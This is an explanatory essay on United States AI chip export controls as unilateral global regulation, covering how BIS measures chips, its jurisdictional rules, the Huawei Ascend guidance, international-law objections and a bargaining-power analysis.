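# United States chip export controls as unilateral global regulation of AI

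## What are AI chip export controls, and how can they regulate other countries?

AI chip export controls are government rules on selling foreign buyers the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States has the most far-reaching rules, which are written and enforced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Since October 2022, BIS has used them mainly to keep the most powerful chips out of China, but buyers in Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have also needed US government permission. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule covering the entire world, the AI diffusion rule, which the next administration withdrew before companies had to comply with it. The United States can set terms for so many other countries largely because few companies can supply the chips.

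### Why AI needs so many chips, and why so few firms make them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed for games and 3D images. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) outlines how GPUs later spread to other work that can be split into many parts and done in parallel. AI chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Its successor, the H200, uses the same silicon design for arithmetic but has more and faster memory.

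A modern AI model is a long series of mathematical operations whose output depends on a huge set of numbers called model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the diffusion rule, briefly describes how developers train a model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Over the past decade, leading developers have increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes far less computation per request, but this work is repeated for each one.

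No single chip can handle this, so developers connect thousands of them into clusters. The think tank IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s in its Colossus fleet as of June 2025.

Very few companies can supply such quantities. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, three American firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia at 67 percent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. The Chinese company Huawei had a small but growing share. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them; TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the H100 and H200. Few companies supply the machines that chip factories like TSMC's need, and the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in making them.

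Governments regulate chips rather than data or algorithms largely because computing power is easier to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that make it a workable target. It is detectable, because big training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; it is excludable, because a government can stop a sale; and it can be counted. Model weights are much harder to control, since a thief can copy them and send them anywhere in the world in moments.

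### Licenses, reexports and diversion

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and specifies which destinations require a license for each item. A license is government permission for a particular transaction. BIS also announces in advance whether it will presume approval of applications, presume denial, or decide case by case. For some transactions it grants a license exception, a standing permission that any seller can use after meeting set conditions.

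US export controls cover more than shipments out of the United States. Suppose a distributor in Singapore lawfully imports servers full of H100s. Selling them to a customer in Indonesia is a reexport, and selling them to another firm in Singapore is an in-country transfer. Either sale can require a US license, even though neither moves anything out of the United States and no American may be involved. Part of the legal basis for this is the foreign direct product rule, which brings chips made in Taiwan under US law.

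BIS is concerned with reexports and transfers because of diversion, the movement of controlled chips from an approved buyer or country to a prohibited one. Licensing the first sale does little to prevent this if the buyer can later ship the chips elsewhere. Ansari points out that the controls depend on the ability to check on buyers after a sale and to detect diversion through third countries (countries other than the United States and the rival it is targeting), but do not themselves provide either ability.

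### How BIS measures a chip

To control powerful chips and leave ordinary ones alone, BIS needed a number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defined one, total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count each step as two operations on their datasheets. TPP is therefore the datasheet's trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. Multiplying by the number of bits puts fast, rough arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on one scale. BIS set its main threshold at 4,800 TPP, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion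 on 16-bit numbers.

For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and BIS counts only the rate without it. The rate without it is half as high, about 990 trillion. So:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The 8-bit figure leads to the same place (3,958, halved, times 8). An H100 is therefore a little more than three times over the line. Analysts often express larger amounts of computing power in H100-equivalents, at about 15,800 TPP each, and the conversion makes the regulations much easier to read. Fifty thousand H100s come to

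50,000 × 15,800 = 790,000,000 TPP

which is the ceiling that BIS set in the diffusion rule for chips going under ordinary licenses to most of the world's countries, per country, through 2027. The H100s and H200s in Colossus alone add up to about four times as much.

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory, so an H100 and an H200 get the same score even though the H200's better memory makes it faster at serving many models to users. A fixed threshold also lets companies design chips that fall just below it. Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down relative of the H100, to fit under the thresholds.

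### From China to third countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first AI chip controls on October 7, 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export or reexport advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, or to transfer them within China. BIS would presume that license applications should be denied in most cases. It justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing power to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to surveil its own citizens.

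BIS issued that document as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public is invited to comment. BIS called the control "new unilateral" and said it would switch to multilateral controls if one of the international export control regimes, in which supplier states agree on common control lists, adopted them. A year later, BIS widened its own control instead.

The October 2023 revision tightened the technical test. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' memo *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes one addition, a limit on "performance density", or total processing performance (TPP) per square millimeter of chip. Without it, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from more, smaller chips.

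For third countries, the change in geography mattered more. BIS extended the license requirement to nearly all the countries on three existing US lists: one for national security concerns, one for missile proliferation, and one for arms embargoes (Country Group D:5, which includes China). Close partners on these lists were exempt. The countries covered include Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the other Gulf states and the Central Asian countries, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings. BIS had listed these countries for older reasons that had little to do with AI. It brought them under the chip controls because of "diversion concerns", meaning that chips might pass through them to China. BIS would presume approval of license applications for most of the added countries, but denial for the embargoed countries, Macau, and any company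 with its headquarters or parent in one of them, wherever the company operated.

Licenses could be hard to get even when there was a presumption of approval. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recounts in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) that Washington granted some licenses to the United Arab Emirates only after months of negotiation with G42, the leading Emirati technology company. In exchange for access to Nvidia chips, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner.

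Meanwhile, officials grew more worried about diversion. They feared that Chinese institutions were renting computing power from overseas data centers, or using shell companies to build their own in places that could still import chips freely. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in various countries where no license was required.

If export controls cover only some third countries, chips can be diverted through the others. In October 2024 BIS tried to speed up approvals for trustworthy buyers by letting data centers apply to become validated end users (VEUs), companies that can receive chips without a license for each shipment in return for security commitments. By January 2025 it had concluded that some risk existed everywhere, even with a vetted buyer in an allied country, and it wrote a license requirement for every destination.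 In a little over two years, a policy aimed at China had grown to set terms for all other countries.

### How a condition of sale becomes a rule of conduct

US chip export controls are a form of unilateral global regulation, in which one state writes rules that bind conduct in many others without their negotiated consent. Ordinary domestic law applies mainly to a state's own territory and people, who can usually influence it, at least in a democracy. A treaty can bind many countries, but only those whose governments sign it. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a possible treaty on chips, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would offer even China a way to regain access to advanced chips in return for verifiable assurances. The American controls give no country a right to such a bargain, and BIS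 can tighten or lift them on its own.

After October 2023, a Malaysian-owned company could buy 10,000 H100s, or 158 million TPP, for a data center in Malaysia without a license, because Malaysia was on none of the three lists. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia needed a license. Under the diffusion rule, the Malaysian-owned company would have needed one too. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year could go through on a signed certification from the buyer, but this order was nearly six times that size. The company could have sought a license, and its chips would then have used up a fifth of Malaysia's national ceiling. Or it could have applied to BIS for validated status, which required disclosing its dealings with government and military bodies in China and other embargoed countries, and accepting American standards for the physical and digital security of its data center.

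Malaysian law requires none of this, and Malaysia's parliament has no vote on it. The controls work through the supplier. Nvidia, or whoever builds the servers, may not ship until the buyer has met the terms, and the buyer can get chips of that quality in that quantity almost nowhere else. Once the chips arrive, the terms govern how the company runs its building and to whom it may resell the equipment. A company that breaks them risks losing future shipments, which it will need as its chips wear out and newer ones replace them.

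These conditions resemble ordinary terms of sale in that the Malaysian company is free to refuse them, so in a sense it consents. But they came from a government, which described its purpose as to "regulate the global diffusion" of advanced AI. Nvidia lobbied hard against them, and no competing American seller could have offered better ones. "Global" needs qualifying, though, because Winter-Levy notes that the diffusion rule would have mainly affected the few countries with the ambition and the means to build very large data centers. Most countries were far from reaching its ceiling of 50,000 advanced chips.

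The rules are also narrow in subject, governing who may hold large amounts of computing power, where, and under what security, but not how safe an AI model must be. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) contrasts them with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and does not single out countries. The Act requires a developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. BIS attached no comparable duty to its chips, and its diffusion rule placed no new limits on access to models through apps or programming interfaces. BIS did list as a benefit of the rule that a slower spread of AI would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. Still, a Malaysian data center that met every security condition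 could have trained a model somewhat short of the most advanced without testing it for safety.

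## What gives US law a hold on chips made and sold abroad?

BIS can bind a Malaysian buyer of Taiwanese-made chips because it regulates items and, through them, the people who handle them. Once an item is subject to the EAR, it generally remains so no matter who owns it. Nearly every legal route BIS uses can apply to a single chip. Suppose an American company designs the chip in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, a factory in Malaysia builds it into a server, an Indonesian operator buys the server for its data center, and a Chinese firm rents the computing power.

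### California: the statute and the design files

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction. BIS may also list foreign persons it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy and restrict what anyone sends them, as it explains in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

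Congress left it largely to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to decide which items US export controls cover. BIS does this in Part 734 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover everything inside the United States, including goods passing through, and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. They also cover foreign-made products with more than a set share of controlled American content, and some foreign-made products of American technology. Whether an item covered by the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it.

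When a chip designer in California sends its files to Taiwan, it exports technology and must check whether it needs a license. Showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the California office also counts as an export, to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Few governments would dispute US authority in these cases, since they involve an American company on American soil.

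### Taiwan: the foreign direct product rule

BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to claim jurisdiction over finished chips that have never been in the United States. The rule has one test for the product and another for the destination.

A foreign-made chip can meet the product test in two ways. It may be the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as circuit-design software, or it may come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such technology. That equipment can be a testing machine, and it can be built anywhere. BIS can therefore claim jurisdiction over a Taiwanese chip made with a Dutch or Japanese machine if the machine's maker relied on the listed technology. The chip must also be of a controlled type, such as an AI chip above the performance threshold. In practice, nearly every advanced AI chip in the world meets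 the test. *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), a legal essay by the law student Shivam Kumar on Völkerrechtsblog, notes that all advanced chips depend on American technology at some stage.

The destination test varies because BIS has written several versions of the rule. In August 2026 there were eleven, including ones for Iran, Russia and supercomputers in China. The version for advanced computing covers any destination worldwide. This scope comes from the AI diffusion rule, most of which BIS formally rescinded in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope. A chip that TSMC ships to a Norwegian company is therefore subject to the EAR, although the shipment normally needs no license. To require one, BIS would only have to add Norway to the countries that need a license, as it did with Malaysia,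 Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

At this stage, the duty falls on TSMC and the company that packages the chip. A factory that makes chips to other firms' designs may not know what a design is for, and a customer may lie about it. In January 2025, BIS addressed this problem in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which requires factories and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless they have specified grounds to treat them otherwise. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, therefore has to investigate its customers on behalf of a US agency.

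### Malaysia: the de minimis rule

The Malaysian factory builds the chip into a server with memory, cables, a case and many other parts. Under the de minimis rule, an older basis for jurisdiction, a foreign-made product bound for most destinations falls under the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. For a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran, the limit is 10 percent.

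Only some American parts count. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content as US-origin items that would need a license, or a license exception, to go to the product's final destination. Suppose the server sells for $300,000 and contains $60,000 worth of American-made parts that count for both Indonesia and Iran. The share is

60,000 ÷ 300,000 = 20 percent

and on this test alone the factory could sell the server to Indonesia without regard to the EAR, but not to Iran. If the parts needed a license only for Iran, the share for Indonesia would be zero.

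The exemption for foreign-made goods with little US content rarely helps the maker of an AI server. The foreign direct product rule covers a controlled chip even when it will be built into a computer, so adding Malaysian and Korean parts does not exempt it. BIS has also set the threshold for US content at zero for some goods, including a class of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, when they are bound for the production of advanced chips. BIS lifts the zero threshold for machines first exported from a country that controls them itself, so a government can free its manufacturers from this rule by adopting a similar one. Japan put such machines on its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

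### Indonesia: reexport, transfer and rental

Since November 2026 the Malaysian factory has needed a license to ship the server to Indonesia, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. If the Indonesian operator later sells the server to another firm in Jakarta, it becomes the responsible party.

Renting is harder to cover because the Chinese customer never touches the server, which stays in the same building under the same owner. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud companies could require a license if those companies used them to train models for Chinese firms. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that the warning relied on "catch-all" controls, which apply to any item based on its intended use. BIS did not write a specific license requirement for large rentals until November 2026. The legal basis was already in Part 734, which defines an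 in-country transfer as a change in the end user *or the end use* of an item within one country. Under that definition, the Indonesian operator can make a transfer by taking on a new customer, without moving or selling anything.

### Lists and letters

BIS can also regulate by naming the buyer. It usually requires a license to send a company on its Entity List anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that other buyers could get without one. For Huawei and some other listed companies, special versions of the foreign direct product rule cover a much wider range of foreign-made goods than the standard rule does, whenever one of those companies is the buyer, end user or intermediary. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* announced tighter restrictions on Huawei in August 2020 and the listing of another 38 of its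 affiliates.

Naming affiliates one at a time is slow, and a listed firm can always set up another. On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed firms own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, alone or together. For example, an Indonesian data center company owned 30 percent by a Chinese firm under the Huawei-style restrictions and 25 percent by a listed firm under milder ones would have come under the stricter restrictions in full, because the two stakes total 55 percent. If the second shareholder had not been listed, the rule would not have covered the company.

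In November 2025, BIS suspended this affiliates rule for a year. It has since extended the suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027, so the rule is not in force as of December 2026. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. On November 9, 2026, the day the extension took effect, China's commerce ministry announced that it would continue to suspend its own measures against certain American companies, also for two months. The ministry said this carried out the consensus from the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Joint ventures in Indonesia or Brazil will find out in January whether they can still buy American goods freely, though their governments are not party to the US-China talks.

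The quickest tool is the is-informed letter. BIS can tell one company that it needs a license for stated items or customers, with immediate effect and without publishing a rule. A letter can also tell a company that particular foreign-made goods fall under the EAR. Only two officials may authorize such notice, and they can give it orally if a written version follows within two working days. The public often learns of a letter only from the company that received it. Nvidia, for example, told investors in April 2025 that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China.

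### Why firms obey without a local law

Indonesian law does not require the Indonesian operator to follow any of these rules, and BIS has no police there. Its officials may investigate and inspect shipments abroad, but Part 734 commits them to respecting the host country's laws as far as possible. Under the EAR, obeying its own country's law does not excuse a company that breaks American law.

BIS can withhold goods, and the Entity List lets it do so without waiting for a violation. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* notes that BIS said in May 2025 that it might list foreign companies for activities contrary to its policies, even if they had not violated the EAR. A listing restricts the supply of items to a company but does not ban all dealings with it, so Kumar goes a little too far in claiming that no American can do business with a listed company. But Kumar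 is surely right about the incentive to comply. Most large technology firms need American software, parts or customers, and for many of them a listing would threaten their survival while doing far less harm to the United States.

Companies then pass the pressure to comply down the supply chain. BIS offers a model certificate in which a supplier states that an item would fall under the EAR if it went to certain destinations or users. To protect its own supply of chips, the Malaysian server maker will want similar assurances about resale from its Indonesian customer. Once the customer signs, a requirement with no force in Indonesian law becomes a contractual promise that an Indonesian court might well enforce.

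### Huawei's Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS applied this reasoning to chips that no American company had designed, made or sold. Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three of them, the 910B, 910C and 910D, but it applies to any chip above the control threshold from a company headquartered in China, wherever the factory is. General Prohibition 10, a provision of the EAR, works somewhat like a ban on handling stolen goods. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated, or is about to violate, the EAR in connection with that item.

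The argument starts from the foreign direct product rule, under which the chip is subject to the EAR because Huawei's engineers probably used American software, or the factory probably used equipment derived from American technology. Huawei would have needed a license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send back the finished chips. Without those licenses, making the chip probably violated the EAR, and anyone who uses it risks fines, imprisonment or the loss of access to American exports.

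A company in Jakarta may not know what happened between Huawei and its factory, but Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, argues that the guidance itself supplies that knowledge. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains that "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. By announcing that violations are likely, BIS has put everyone on notice, much as an is-informed letter does for one company. BIS did something similar in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of the EAR, so that mechanics who serviced them could no longer claim ignorance.

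The guidance tells prospective users to check with their supplier that the necessary American licenses exist. An Indonesian operator, for example, would have to ask Huawei for proof that the US government had approved the manufacture of Huawei's own chip. BIS exempts only those who obtain a chip purely to test what it can do. Its officials have since told industry groups that they read the prohibition broadly and would apply it to a company that supplies any component for a server containing such a chip, or updates software that supports one. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, because a firm that sells, say, a power supply is arguably not using or servicing the chip.

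BIS's press release announcing the guidance went further than the guidance itself. It said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, as Global Times reported in *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025). The Chinese government accused Washington of undermining the trade talks they had just held in Geneva. Within days BIS changed the release to describe the guidance as "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, and The Japan Times noted that the reference to the whole world was gone. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that Beijing had objected through bilateral channels. After the change, China's commerce ministry still called the guidance discriminatory and market-distorting in essence, according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate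 correction* (2025).

The edit changed less than it seemed to. The guidance still addresses all persons and companies "in the United States and abroad", and Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* advised clients that it amounts to a prohibition for non-Americans too. But BIS stopped claiming that a violation is certain. General Prohibition 10 requires an actual violation connected with the particular chip, and BIS has presumed one without showing it. "Risks" is therefore more accurate, and perhaps nearly as effective, because a cautious company will avoid a chip that might bring it a US penalty.

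### Is it lawful?

International law recognizes several grounds on which a state may make rules. The strongest is territory, which many states extend to acts abroad that have substantial effects at home. A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Under the protective principle, it may act against foreigners abroad who threaten its security, for example by spying or counterfeiting its currency. Other grounds cover universal crimes such as piracy and, more controversially, attacks on a state's citizens, but these have little to do with chips. A state's right to enforce its rules is much more limited, and it may not send officers to compel anyone in another state's territory without that state's consent.

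The California part of the chip's journey easily satisfies these principles. The Malaysian sale to Indonesia takes place outside American territory and between foreigners, so the United States has to rely on effects or on protection. That argument is reasonable if the chip is likely to end up in a Chinese weapons laboratory, but much weaker if the buyer is an operator in Jakarta that hosts a bank's customer service software. BIS in effect adds another ground, that goods and technology keep a kind of nationality, but international law has no settled rule that they do.

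European governments disputed the reach of US export law in 1982. The Reagan administration was trying to hold up a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June it extended its export ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to independent European firms making turbines and other equipment under American licenses. The European Community formally protested in August that the measures broke international law. It argued, among other things, that goods and technology have no nationality that could give a state power over the people who hold them abroad. France ordered a French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade to direct British firms to honor their contracts. A Dutch court held that the American rules did not excuse a US-owned company in the Netherlands from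 its contract with a French buyer. Washington penalized several of the firms, then lifted the sanctions in November.

The dispute did not settle the law, because the United States withdrew the measures without conceding the principle. It did show that firms can defy American controls when their own governments order them to. But the Europeans were in a strong position because their factories already had the designs and much of the equipment. A data center operator today needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, and a government such as Indonesia's cannot make TSMC ship them.

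Trade law seems to give a complainant a stronger initial argument, but it has an exception for national security. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the core treaty on trade in goods, forbids members to restrict exports to one another through quotas or licenses. License requirements for chips fit that description, and a fixed national ceiling fits it even better. But Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include traffic in arms and in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and a time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

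The United States has long maintained that only the state invoking Article XXI can judge whether it applies. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rejected this view in 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case Ukraine brought over Russian limits on the passage of Ukrainian goods to Central Asia. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. It gave states wide freedom to define their security interests and choose their measures, but required good faith and at least a plausible connection between the measures and the emergency. Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were an emergency and that its measures met these requirements.

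Washington could make a decent case under this standard for controls on chips to China, given how BIS describes their military uses. It would be harder to use tension with China to justify restrictions on Indonesia, with which the United States has no emergency. Washington would reply that chips leak through third countries, and a panel might find that plausible for some of them, but the argument would be harder to make about a low-risk country that has never had a smuggling case. China opened a WTO complaint about the chip controls in December 2022, but no panel had applied the GATT to them as of June 2026, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Even a ruling against the controls might achieve little. When panels ruled against American steel and aluminum tariffs in 2022, the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, and the appeals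 remain undecided.

Kumar's essay makes a broader objection to the diffusion rule's division of the world into three groups. The United Nations Charter rests on the sovereign equality of states, and Kumar argues that one state undermines it by sorting all the others, with no duty to explain its choices and no forum where they can appeal. This is not a very strong argument that the rule is illegal. Sovereign equality means that states have equal legal standing, and it has never obliged a state to sell its goods to all others on equal terms. Kumar also accepts that states have a general right to control their exports. The complaint about procedure is more persuasive. Kumar asks for published criteria, a say for the affected countries and some means of review, but admits that this system would still sort countries, only more openly.

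China calls this "long-arm jurisdiction". When BIS issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, the Chinese commerce ministry complained that it extended extraterritorial jurisdiction and obstructed third parties' normal trade with China. A researcher at a Chinese trade association told Global Times that the Ascend guidance curbed other countries' freedom to choose alternative technologies. That criticism is fair, because the guidance discourages an Indonesian firm, for example, from buying a Chinese product that is legal in both countries. But China's objection in principle has been less convincing since October 2025, when it announced similar controls on rare earths, covering foreign-made goods with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese material by value. It suspended those controls the following month.

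The United States argues that a state may set terms for its own technology because nobody has to buy it. In 1982 American officials pointed out that European manufacturers had agreed in their license contracts to follow US export rules. The argument works well for the first buyer, and tolerably for the Indonesian operator, who at least knows that the server contains an Nvidia chip. It gets weaker with every step away from an American seller. When the American contribution is technology inside a Dutch machine in a Taiwanese factory, the buyer of the chip has agreed to very little, and the buyer of a Huawei Ascend chip has chosen it because it is not American.

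Other governments have hardly any formal ways to make these points to BIS. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the agency from the usual duty to consult the public before issuing a rule, and largely from ordinary court review of its decisions. BIS accepted written comments on the diffusion rule until mid-May 2025, four months after the rule had legally taken effect. Foreign governments could comment on the same terms as chip companies and private citizens. BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule, and on May 17, the day after the comment deadline, the Federal Register showed 67 comments.

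## Why would the technology leader impose rules instead of negotiating them?

For most of the past 75 years, the United States negotiated its export controls, mostly with other countries that sold advanced technology and much less with those that bought it. In 2022, BIS left room for the international export control regimes to take over its AI chip controls. But it did not wait for them, partly because they were slow and deadlocked and partly because it could get much of what it wanted alone.

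### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes it as an informal forum associated with NATO, where members coordinated their controls and reviewed possible exports to the Soviet Union and other proscribed destinations. By 1989, according to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, it included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

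CoCom made all its decisions unanimously, and none were binding under international law. According to an early 1980s CIA paper, unanimity made the controls stronger when members agreed but gave each of them a veto when their security and trade interests diverged. Washington could tolerate this arrangement because its adversary was not a member and the allies who were members needed American help. Even this negotiated system had considerable American pressure behind it, since a 1951 US law, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc.

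After the Cold War, the 17 members agreed to end CoCom, and it ceased to exist on March 31, 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history. The Wassenaar Arrangement, its successor, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses. Its 42 members include Russia.

Wassenaar kept the unanimity rule, and since 2022 Russia has used it to block new entries on the control lists. A June 2026 backgrounder from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that several major proposals have failed. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the other members cannot expel Russia, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion and creating one would need Russia's vote. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that the export control regimes still made small updates to their lists in 2025,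 and that the European Union and a growing number of states have adopted blocked proposals as their own controls.

Russia's veto is only part of the explanation. Washington was already restricting chip technology to China in 2018, before the vetoes began. Wassenaar's founding document also says that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", while the chip controls are directed against particular states. Members agree on which items to control, but each government decides which sales to license, so a Wassenaar listing for AI chips would have left every supplier country free to sell them to China. American officials have also put less effort into the regimes lately. According to SIPRI, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

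The leader can also act faster alone. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* says that adding an item to the Wassenaar lists can take up to three years even in favorable circumstances. Nvidia responded to the October 2022 controls by selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips, including the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. BIS restricted the H800 a year later. If BIS had needed three years, Nvidia could have kept selling the chip to China until late 2025.

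Talks with one government at a time can go faster than talks with a group, but they have to be repeated with each government. The Netherlands, a close ally, issued its own license requirement for chipmaking machines in June 2023, eight months after the American rule. Washington's talks with the Emirati company G42 took months. CSIS counts nearly 150 countries with weak oversight of sensitive exports, and a published rule covers all of them at once.

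The buyers would have had little say in Wassenaar either. The member list in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* includes India, Mexico and South Africa, but not Malaysia, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. The chip controls did not replace a system in which these last four countries had a vote, so real negotiation with them would have required a new one.

### A choice without the old option

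A rule also changes the other side's options. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber used this idea to explain why some countries join international arrangements that leave them worse off than before, whereas the usual theory holds that countries join because everyone gains. He argued that the losers stay because the winners have "go-it-alone power" and would keep benefiting if the losers left. The losers are therefore choosing between the new arrangement and exclusion from it. Gruber's later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2004), describes this as the capacity to remove the status quo from the set of feasible alternatives.

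Gruber's examples are European monetary union and NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement among the United States, Canada and Mexico. Gruber (1999) argued in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* that the Mexican and Canadian governments intensely disliked NAFTA but joined, without being bullied, to avoid being left behind.

Chip controls fit this pattern well. Until October 2023, a company in Kazakhstan could order H100s much as one in Norway could. Since then, it has had to accept American terms or go without American chips. Gruber's theory implies that most countries will accept the terms even though they preferred the old arrangement, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they approve.

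But the theory also requires that the leader still benefit when others refuse. If Kazakhstan alone refuses, Nvidia loses a few sales and fewer chips might end up in China. If a dozen large buyers refuse and turn to Huawei, Washington has helped its rival grow. Go-it-alone power is therefore stronger against one country than against many. Richard Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, praised Gruber's insight into why states join such institutions but disputed the explanation for the decline of balancing, in which weaker states resist a stronger one by joining together or building up their own strength. For chips, balancing is the more worrying possibility for Washington.

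A small illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much a leader can demand. Suppose a country values American chips at 10. Its best alternative, perhaps Chinese chips or older ones, is worth b, and the American conditions cost it c. The country accepts if

10 − c ≥ b

The leader can therefore demand at most 10 − b, which is 8 if b is 2 and 3 if b is 7.

Suppose the leader sets c at 6 for the country whose alternative is worth 2. Before the rule, the country had chips worth 10 to it, with no conditions. Now it gets 10 − 6 = 4 if it accepts or 2 if it refuses. It accepts and is less than half as well off as before.

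The same numbers help explain why a leader might prefer to impose its terms. If whatever the country gives up is worth the same amount to the leader, bargaining as equals and splitting the 8 evenly would give the leader 4, while a single take-it-or-leave-it offer could give it nearly 8. The single offer works only if the country believes the leader will refuse to negotiate, which is doubtful because walking away from a deal at 4 would hurt the leader too. A published rule makes the refusal more believable, because the official handling the application cannot rewrite it. The advantage of imposing terms shrinks as the country's alternative improves. With b at 7, equal bargaining would give the leader 1.5 and a single offer nearly 3.

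### When refusing pays

Gruber's theory explains why a weaker country gives in, but not which countries a leader will pressure. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) addresses that question for financial regulation, where the United States was dominant. In Simmons's account, the leader writes a rule for its own reasons, and what follows depends on whether other countries gain by copying it and how much harm the leader suffers if they do not.

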